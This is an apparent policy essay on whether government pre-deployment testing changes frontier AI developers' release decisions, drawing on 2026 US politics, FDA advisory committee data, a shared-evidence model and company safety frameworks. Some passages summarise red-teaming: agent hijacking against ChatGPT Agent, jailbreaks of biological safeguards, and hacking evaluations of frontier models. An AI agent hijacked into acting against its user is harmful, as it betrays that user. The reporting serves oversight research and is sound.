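Sacks at first seemed comfortable with the suspension of Fable 5. InfoQ (2026) quoted him as saying the administration hoped that Anthropic would fix the safety issue and that the model would return to general release. After the request to OpenAI, he warned that the country was departing from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril," according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks then argued that the United States would lose the AI race if it was slowed down by rules that other countries ignored.

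He objects to delay, and his objection has some force on safety grounds too, because holding back an American model achieves little if a comparable one comes out elsewhere a few weeks later. The objection is weaker if defenders can use those weeks to repair the flaws that such a model could find, which is one purpose of giving trusted partners early access.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected more to the secrecy and discretion involved. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, he called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, used almost the same phrase. It feared that a president could use secret approvals to reward allies and punish enemies. It still thought the executive might sometimes need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous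 model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

Even while protesting the suspension, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Mark Pincus, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build anything with "a moving target". Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in the same article that companies might learn to game clear benchmarks.

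The term "de facto licensing" fits the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 fairly well, since neither company could offer its model broadly until officials were satisfied. But the term is too strong for the system as a whole. A licensing system would have a known standard and require every developer to meet it before release. In 2026, the government had no published standard, and developers could legally stay out of the framework.

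### The Super Intelligence Force and the new Congress

In the autumn, the administration moved back towards relying on the companies. On 29 September, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's main commitments as safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. All of them are voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

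On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the material released by then that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

Members of the White House AI task force have talked mainly about accountability. Scott Kupor, the vice chair, said on 12 October that companies must vet their products before release, and that the government was considering how to verify their claims independently (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Five days later, Clayton said the group was considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Officials would get better evidence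 from verification and learn of failures sooner from incident reports, but neither measure would by itself require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

New technical guidance also leaves the decision with the companies. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that organisations should assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and begin only when their leadership is satisfied.

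The American testers may be becoming less independent of the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also noted that the centre had no permanent director. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought the connection could bring it more money and prominence. The accounts of this arrangement are anonymous, and there is no evidence yet that anyone has changed a finding. But developers have less reason to trust an assessment if they suspect that the testers answer to the officials pressing them about a release.

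A law could settle who decides, but it would probably need the president's agreement, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (1 December), the podcast host Rob Wiblin counted at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill would normally need 60 Senate votes, which Wiblin thought was probably possible. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even with every Democrat's vote, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

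## How often do decision-makers follow expert review that does not bind them?

Without such a law, a government test is usually advice that the developer may ignore. Too few cases are public to calculate how often developers do. Much better data exist for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. The FDA sometimes asks outside experts to vote on a drug before it decides, and researchers have compared hundreds of these votes with the agency's later decisions.

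### What an advisory committee does

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA typically convenes one when an application raises a difficult scientific question. A median of 15 members took part in each meeting, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). About half were permanent members, who generally serve for several years, and the rest joined for a particular meeting because of their expertise. Most members are medical or scientific experts, but some represent patients, consumers or industry. Members must disclose their financial interests beforehand and stay out of meetings that could affect those interests.

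With rare exceptions, the meetings are open to the public. Members vote on the FDA's questions and then explain their votes. On 30 April 2026, for example, a committee considered AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant. In the company's trial, patients switched to the drug as soon as tests found a certain mutation, whereas doctors normally change treatment only when the disease progresses. The FDA asked whether the trial had shown a clinically meaningful benefit, and the committee voted 6–3 that it had not. A former FDA official who attended said the panel had become "fixated" on overall survival, which the trial was not designed to measure with statistical significance (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*).

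The FDA may depart from a committee's vote because it has new evidence or because it weighs the same evidence differently. After a committee voted against camizestrant, AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug, the FDA asked the company for further analyses and postponed its decision so it could review them (Fierce Biotech, *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*). It then approved the drug in September. In 2019, a committee voted 8–5 to wait for more trial results before approving selinexor, another cancer drug, but the FDA approved it without them.

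### Agreement after one year and after several

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or other medical products. The FDA departed from their advice in 22% of cases. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 62 of these cases and more lenient in 21. In 48 of the 62, the FDA turned down a new product that the committee had supported, though it later approved 29 of those products. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. Zhang and colleagues found no association between disagreement and media coverage, speakers from the public, or advisers' conflicts of interest.

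*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions by November 2022 matched 88% of the 298 votes that could be compared. For new drugs, the agency had followed 97% of votes for approval but only 67% of votes against. By this measure, the FDA looks more lenient than its advisers, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found.

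Most of the contradiction disappears once the timing is taken into account. Zhang and colleagues gave the FDA one year to act, while the figures of 97% and 67% allow between one and almost 13 years. Daval and colleagues also published one-year figures for new drugs:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
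| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year, the FDA disagreed with 30 of these votes and was stricter in 22 of those cases. By November 2022, it disagreed with 25 and was more lenient in 20, because it had kept approving drugs with positive votes as well as drugs with negative ones. For approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

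A late approval therefore does not always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers, since the company may have produced better evidence after the vote. In six cases, a committee that had voted against a drug met again and voted for it. But the FDA rarely reconvened a committee, so most never gave an opinion on the new evidence. The later column of the table leaves out votes that a second meeting replaced.

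The agency approved a drug within a year of a vote against it in 8 of 66 cases (12%). By November 2022, it had approved 20 of 60. These are the relevant figures if outside review is supposed to keep dangerous products off the market. A negative vote usually meant a long delay, and most of the drugs were still unapproved when the study ended.

Advice to restrict a product already on sale may have less effect. Zhang and colleagues looked at 27 advisory committee meetings on safety measures, such as new warnings or withdrawal from the market. After 12 of them, the FDA failed to take a recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues found only 3 such failures in 26 votes, but they covered a partly different period and allowed the FDA more time to act, so it is uncertain how often the agency does not follow this kind of advice. A tester who finds a flaw in an AI model after release is in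 a similar position to these committees, because customers already depend on the product.

### Do the advisers change the decision?

The FDA might agree with its advisers without being influenced by them. If votes and decisions on new drugs had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 55% of the time after one year, because most votes and most decisions were favourable. They actually matched 86% of the time, so the two are related. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency, that they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organise a committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

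A case from summer 2026 is unusually informative because the FDA's own reviewers disagreed with the committee. The FDA had twice rejected Replimune's melanoma treatment RP1, and its staff told the committee that the trial results could not be interpreted. The committee still voted 10–3 for approval on 30 July. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* quoted a former FDA biologist who expected the agency to reject the treatment again. The primary reviewers recommended rejection, but a senior official overruled them and approved the treatment on 6 August. The vote weighed heavily in that decision, according to an internal memo described in BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*.

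In this case, the committee clearly did more than predict what the reviewers wanted. But the FDA's new leaders were trying to repair relations with drug companies, so the vote may partly have given them public support for what they already wanted to do.

The value of following advice also depends on the quality of the advice. In July 2026, another FDA panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

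### Aducanumab and the decline of the committees

In 2020 an FDA advisory committee voted almost unanimously against aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, but the FDA approved it in 2021. Daval and colleagues considered this the most notable recent controversy over the committees, and thought it showed how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling its advisers without adequate justification. The vote did not bind the FDA, but it was public, so the agency had to defend its decision to people who knew what the experts had concluded.

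An agency can avoid the embarrassment of going against its advisers by not consulting them. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but only 6% of those approved in 2021. The high rate of agreement therefore covers only the decisions that the agency chose to send to committees, which are a shrinking group.

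The decline continued under the second Trump administration. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He considered them redundant and a lot of work for the company and the agency. He later appeared to soften this position, and he resigned in November. The FDA held no drug-related committee meetings between July 2025 and the camizestrant meeting in April 2026.

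BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the FDA went against its advisory committees in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024. In two of the three, it approved a drug that the committee had voted against. The three disagreements are weak evidence of a change, since even at the old rate, three or more in seven would happen about 9% of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is easier to establish.

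The committees regained some of their role in 2026, after several FDA leaders left. The new leadership sent RP1 to a committee and approved it after a favourable vote, and a vaccine panel unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had at first refused to review. However, the FDA still went against a negative vote when it approved camizestrant. The use of non-binding review can evidently change a lot with the people in charge, even when the law stays the same.

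### Why a developer is in a different position

The FDA is a public body that earns nothing from sales of the drugs it reviews, and its officials can expect blame if they approve one that harms people. An AI developer decides on its own product, so it earns money from a release and may lose customers to a rival during a delay. It therefore has more reason than the FDA to play down a warning, even if it understands the warning equally well. The FDA's 12% probably underestimates how often developers would go ahead against clear advice to wait.

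Developers also rarely get such clear advice. An FDA committee answers a question close to the final decision, whereas the American and British institutes expressly declined to say whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were fit for release. When testers make no recommendation, no one can calculate how often developers follow their advice. A developer can also disregard a private finding without explaining why, whereas the FDA had to explain why it went against its committee's advice on aducanumab.

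However, a developer can respond more easily than the FDA in one respect, because it can repair its own product within days, while the FDA has to approve, refuse or restrict what a company has submitted. The best evidence that government tests affect developers' behaviour concerns such repairs.

### What developers have changed after tests

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two sets of repairs. The first concerned ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released. It found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

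CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with "agent hijacking", an attack that makes an AI agent act against its user's interests, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

OpenAI fixed the flaws impressively fast, in one day, but it had strong reasons to act because they endangered its own customers and were easy to fix. The repair does not show what the company would do if a finding called for a three-month delay. The product had also already been released, so the case provides little evidence about release decisions.

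OpenAI's work with UK AISI is more relevant to release. From May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using them for biological harm. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations. The two teams met about once a week. When UK AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI tried again.

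This testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also closed gaps that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

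This is good evidence that government testers can improve a product around launch, although OpenAI chose which examples to publish. The company did not say how many of the reported weaknesses remained, and it mentioned no change to either launch date. Many of the fixes were to OpenAI's own safeguards and settings, so a rival reading the findings could probably have learned more about methods of attack than about its own risks.

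### Delays after companies' own tests

OpenAI has also delayed models, but reportedly to run its own tests. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas (PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reproduces his announcement). It was the model's second delay that summer.

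A clearer case came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said that internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's safety policy uses that level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over such concerns. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations.

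A company can evidently delay a release, against its short-term commercial interest, when its own evidence is worrying enough. This makes it more plausible that a company would also delay a release after an equally worrying government finding, but neither delay was a response to one.

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 is closer to an example of a government finding affecting a release, since OpenAI attributed it to a government request, but a White House request carries pressure that a test result alone does not. A government finding could also have delayed another release without the public learning of it, because the 2024 American agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

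## Does a common assessment bring developers' judgments closer together?

Developers can each take their test results seriously and still disagree about how dangerous a release would be. Evidence they all see should narrow the disagreement. Slightly extending the earlier example of five actors gives a rough idea of how much shared evidence helps and what can go wrong.

### Adding a shared finding

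Suppose the five are developers considering a release whose true value is −1, and their errors are again independent with a standard deviation of 1. At least one of them wrongly releases in 58% of cases, and all five do in about 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a government tester reports a finding to all five before they decide. This is a public signal, meaning evidence that every decision-maker sees, whereas each developer's own evidence is a private signal that only it sees. The finding is unbiased, so it is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average. Its error also has a standard deviation of 1. Since the two signals are equally accurate, a developer should give them equal weight. If *s* is the error in the shared finding and *e* is the error in the developer's own evidence, its new estimate is

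−1 + (*s* + *e*)/2.

The two errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the combined error falls to about 0.71. A developer now releases only if *s* + *e* is greater than 2, which happens about 8% of the time.

The five decisions are no longer independent, because the same *s* enters every estimate. For any given *s*, each developer errs with probability 1 − *F*(2 − *s*), where *F* is again the cumulative distribution function of the error. The chance that at least one of them releases is therefore

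1 − *F*(2 − *s*)^5,

which averages about 24% over all the values that *s* might take. If the finding happens to be exactly right, the chance is 11%. If it makes the release look two standard deviations better than it is, each developer is as likely to release as not, and at least one almost certainly will (97%).

The table compares a shared government finding with other arrangements. In one, each developer gets a separate government test that is as accurate as the shared finding but has its own unrelated error. Comparing the two distinguishes the effect of better evidence from the effect of everyone seeing the same evidence.

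| Evidence behind each decision | A given developer releases | At least one releases | All five release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence only | 16% | 58% | 0.01% |
| Own evidence and a separate test for each | 8% | 34% | 0.0003% |
| Own evidence and one shared finding | 8% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Own evidence and a shared finding with half the error | 1.3% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Everyone's own evidence pooled, one joint decision | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

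Better evidence accounts for most of the reduction, cutting the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 34%. The chance falls further, to 24%, because the developers' estimates now move together, which leaves fewer separate chances for one of them to be unusually optimistic. But this also makes developers more likely to make the same mistake, so the chance that all five release rises from 0.01% to about 0.4%. That is still small, but it matters if five dangerous models on the market would do more harm than one.

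The effect is similar when a release would be beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues noted that one or two overly cautious actors rarely prevent a good step, since somebody else will usually take it. If the true value were +1, the chance that nobody released would rise from 0.01% to 0.4% with the shared finding.

A shared finding is therefore useful, but much less so than pooling everything the developers know. It could come close if it were accurate enough. If its error were half that of a developer's own evidence, it should get four times the weight, and each developer would then be as well informed as if all five had pooled their private evidence. That is a demanding standard, given how few tasks some of the 2024 tests contained. The developers would also have to know how accurate the finding was.

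In the model, each developer gives the government's finding the same weight as its own estimate, which halves the spread between the developers' estimates. Any other number given that weight would have the same effect, even a badly biased one, so agreement among developers is not evidence that their decisions have become safer.

The model probably also exaggerates how much a government test adds. In a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas conceded that real actors probably do not have independent information. AI developers read much of the same research and use many of the same public benchmarks. If half the variance in their private errors were already common to all of them, the chance of at least one harmful release would be 41% without the government's finding and 18% with it. The test would still cut the risk by more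 than half, but it would prevent fewer mistakes than if the errors were independent.

### A common finding, a common test or a common tester

The model also assumes that all five developers are judging the same act and reading the same finding. A real pre-deployment test examines one developer's AI model, and the result goes to that developer, so the companies may share only the standard used for testing.

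A common finding is a single result that several developers use in their decisions. With a common test, each developer's model attempts the same tasks under the same scoring rules, but each developer may see only its own result. With a common tester, the same institution examines all the models, possibly with different tasks.

The common tester is the best established, since all five major American developers had testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026. A tester with access to all five companies' models can use what it learns from one to examine the next, even if it never shares one company's results with another. NIST said the agreements "support information-sharing", but it described sharing within government, where evaluators from several agencies give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. It did not say that developers would see each other's results.

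Common tests exist too, mainly for hacking. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. UK AISI also ran several OpenAI models on the same simulation. The classified American hacking benchmark could become another common test for the developers that choose to take part.

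Giving two models the same tasks doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI warned that their agent software might suit some models better than others. They also usually gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, even though the models cost different amounts to run. They said their comparisons could not reliably rank the models.

Making scores comparable can also make them less accurate. UK AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) to compare models over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, and newer models benefit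 most from a larger allowance. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. The tasks had become too easy to measure the most capable models well, and developers most need good evidence about those models.

A common test would probably produce results between the table's rows for separate tests and a shared finding. If its errors on different models were unrelated, it would work like a separate test for each developer, with a 34% chance of at least one harmful release. That chance would fall to 24%, as with a shared finding, if the tasks caused the same error for every model, but the risk of a collective mistake would be greater.

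Shared findings are rarer, since rivals learn a result only if someone publishes it or passes it on. UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 under the models' names. Developers can also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models and safeguards, threats to models, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks (*FMF Information Sharing*). The forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared information of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks.

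A company could presumably use this channel to tell rivals what a government tester had found. But the forum does not mention government findings among its examples, and the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happens. The channel also leaves out xAI, an important developer. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, named its six members in congressional testimony as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum has said, however, that it wants to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership.

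Developers may learn little about their own models even from published findings about another company's. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. It also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. If results can change this much between two versions of one model, another developer cannot safely apply them to its own model. It can still learn what kinds of attack to test for and what a competitor's model can already do.

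### Whether release decisions have become more alike

The joint tests of 2024 provide almost no evidence that a common assessment brings developers' judgments closer together. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their models, but the findings gave neither company much reason to hold back, so they would probably have made the same decisions without a common tester.

The spring of 2026 is more informative, because the models were more dangerous and the companies at first made different decisions about access despite similar scores on the same government test. On 30 April, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview, and had done better than Mythos Preview on shorter hacking tasks. (UK AISI later reported three successes for GPT-5.5.) According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic had given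 Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and kept a less restricted version for vetted defenders.

By June the two companies' approaches looked much more alike. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that OpenAI had a similar arrangement for its models with hacking abilities.

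The UK finding may have contributed to this. Anthropic had expected six to 18 months to pass before another company released a model with hacking abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, but UK AISI published its result for GPT-5.5 just over three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Because GPT-5.5 could do nearly as much, keeping Mythos Preview from the public protected people less than Anthropic had expected. A shared finding can therefore bring developers' judgments closer together by giving the more cautious developer less reason to hold a model back.

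However, Anthropic gave a different reason, having said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards. In late May it reported "swift progress" on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It also had a commercial reason to sell its best model more widely. The White House had reportedly urged it not to broaden access to Mythos Preview, so even its earlier caution may not have been entirely its own. Two companies adopting a similar form of release over a few months is weak evidence that a common test changed what either believed about the risk.

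### What a natural experiment would look like

Better evidence could come from a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes who receives a common assessment and researchers compare developers' decisions with and without the assessment. The event should be unrelated to how risky the models are or how cautious their developers are. Researchers would also need a measure of agreement, such as whether models with similar test scores launch with similar safeguards and to similar groups of users.

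The American agreements offer one possible comparison, because Anthropic and OpenAI joined in 2024 and the other three companies only in May 2026. If a common tester brings judgments together, the first two companies' decisions should have become more alike after 2024, and the other three companies' decisions should have moved closer to theirs after May 2026. But the companies chose to sign, perhaps because they already thought alike. Also, within about two months of the second date, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a third, so any convergence after that might reflect fear of the government rather than the evidence from its tests.

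An event in September 2026 comes closer in one respect, because the change came from outside the companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give their latest models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Researchers could compare these launches with earlier ones that followed British tests, to see whether the two companies' choices of safeguards and early users became less alike.

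Even this comparison would be difficult to interpret. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared. A senior American official told Politico that it "has been our policy with every new frontier model", and if so, there was no change in September to study. The request also left the American tests in place, so the companies would have lost one common tester and kept another. With only three models from two companies, a difference in how they were released could easily have some other cause.

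## Why can developers accept the same finding and decide differently?

Developers who agree about how dangerous a release is may still disagree about whether the danger is acceptable. Suppose three developers are each considering a release and accept that it carries a 1% chance of a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 1% of 100 units, or 1 unit. The first developer values the release at 0.5 units, the second at 0.8 and the third at 1.5. If each goes ahead only when the value exceeds the expected loss, the first two hold back and the third releases.

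Better shared evidence does not change this. A more thorough test might make all three developers more certain that the chance is 1%, and the third would still release. None of the three has made a mistake, whereas in the earlier model of five developers, whoever released a harmful AI model had misjudged it.

A finding can change a developer's decision if it moves the estimated probability of a loss far enough. A developer that values a release at *b* and faces a possible loss *L* will release when the probability of the loss is below *b*/*L*. The three developers' thresholds are therefore 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.5%. If a test showed that the probability was 0.3%, all three would release, and at 2% none would. Between 0.5% and 1.5%, they would decide differently, however accurate the test was.

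The example also assumes that each developer counts the whole loss. Most of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on people outside the company, and a developer may give their losses less weight than its own. If the first developer counted only 40% of the loss, it would calculate an expected loss of 0.4 and release too.

In practice, tests don't measure the probability of loss, so two companies could accept the same score and still disagree about how likely real attackers are to do damage. More evidence could narrow that disagreement, because it is about facts.

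### What the companies' policies say about hacking

A developer could publish the level of risk it accepts, but hardly any do so clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may have a clearer standard in practice.

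Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models UK AISI compared in spring 2026, have quite different policies on hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The higher threshold is "Critical", which OpenAI could not rule out for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. OpenAI is fairly specific about the harm it means, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it is much vaguer about probability, requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

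Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of research. There was probably no hacking threshold in April either, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, because the policy's change log lists no removal of one since the February rewrite. But Anthropic had left room to act on dangers the policy doesn't list. A revision dated 2 April, five days before it announced the model, clarified that it might pause development or deployment even when its specific commitments did not require it.

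| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold for hacking | None | High and Critical |
| Condition for releasing a model above it | None specific to hacking | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
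| Role of rivals' models | Anthropic may cite them to justify going ahead, but its board and a separate trust must then approve | OpenAI counts them as part of the existing risk, and may relax its safeguards under three conditions |

Even with a published threshold, a government test may not show whether a model has crossed it. UK AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them. Completing such an attack is evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not show that the model could beat a "reasonably hardened" target. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high.

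The policy required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in the policy that it expected to update it before any model reached that level. It had not yet done so on 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then the company had paused much of its work on Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, and the release began two days later.

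The threshold evidently affected what OpenAI did, somewhat to its disadvantage. But OpenAI was still working out which safeguards would be enough when it already had the model and planned to sell it. It has since added more formal checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own standards.

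### What changes when a rival has released

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the company that paused will lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

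Suppose the third developer in the example has released its model, so the 1% chance of disaster now exists whatever the other two do. If a second, similar model would raise the chance to 1.2%, releasing it would add an expected loss of 0.2. The first two developers value their own releases at 0.5 and 0.8, so both now have a reason to go ahead, even though their values and their evidence about the danger haven't changed. If each adds 0.2 percentage points, the total chance rises to 1.4%, although two of the three developers originally thought 1% was too much.

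OpenAI's policy similarly allows it to lower its requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical ability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

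These conditions limit how far standards can fall, since OpenAI has to keep its standards above those of the rival it is responding to. But the limit depends on the rival's standards, so one careless developer can lead to weaker safeguards on other developers' models. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

Anthropic must follow extra steps if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in its decision to go ahead. If it also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors' models and protections and explain how the comparison affected its judgment. Under other commitments, comparing itself with rivals can require Anthropic to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment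 until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. "Highly capable" here refers to automating AI research, so a model that was dangerous only because it was good at hacking would not trigger either commitment.

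A common tester could make these clauses work better, because a company is poorly placed to check its competitors' safeguards. A developer would lose an excuse for relaxing its own safeguards if a government tester found that a rival's model was less capable than people feared, but would gain one if the tester found that the model was just as capable and easier to misuse.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

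The closest real case of two developers responding differently to similar findings came in spring 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available. GPT-5.5 was already available when UK AISI published its evaluation on 30 April (Willison, 2026). Schneier (2026) also noted this contrast on 13 May in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*.

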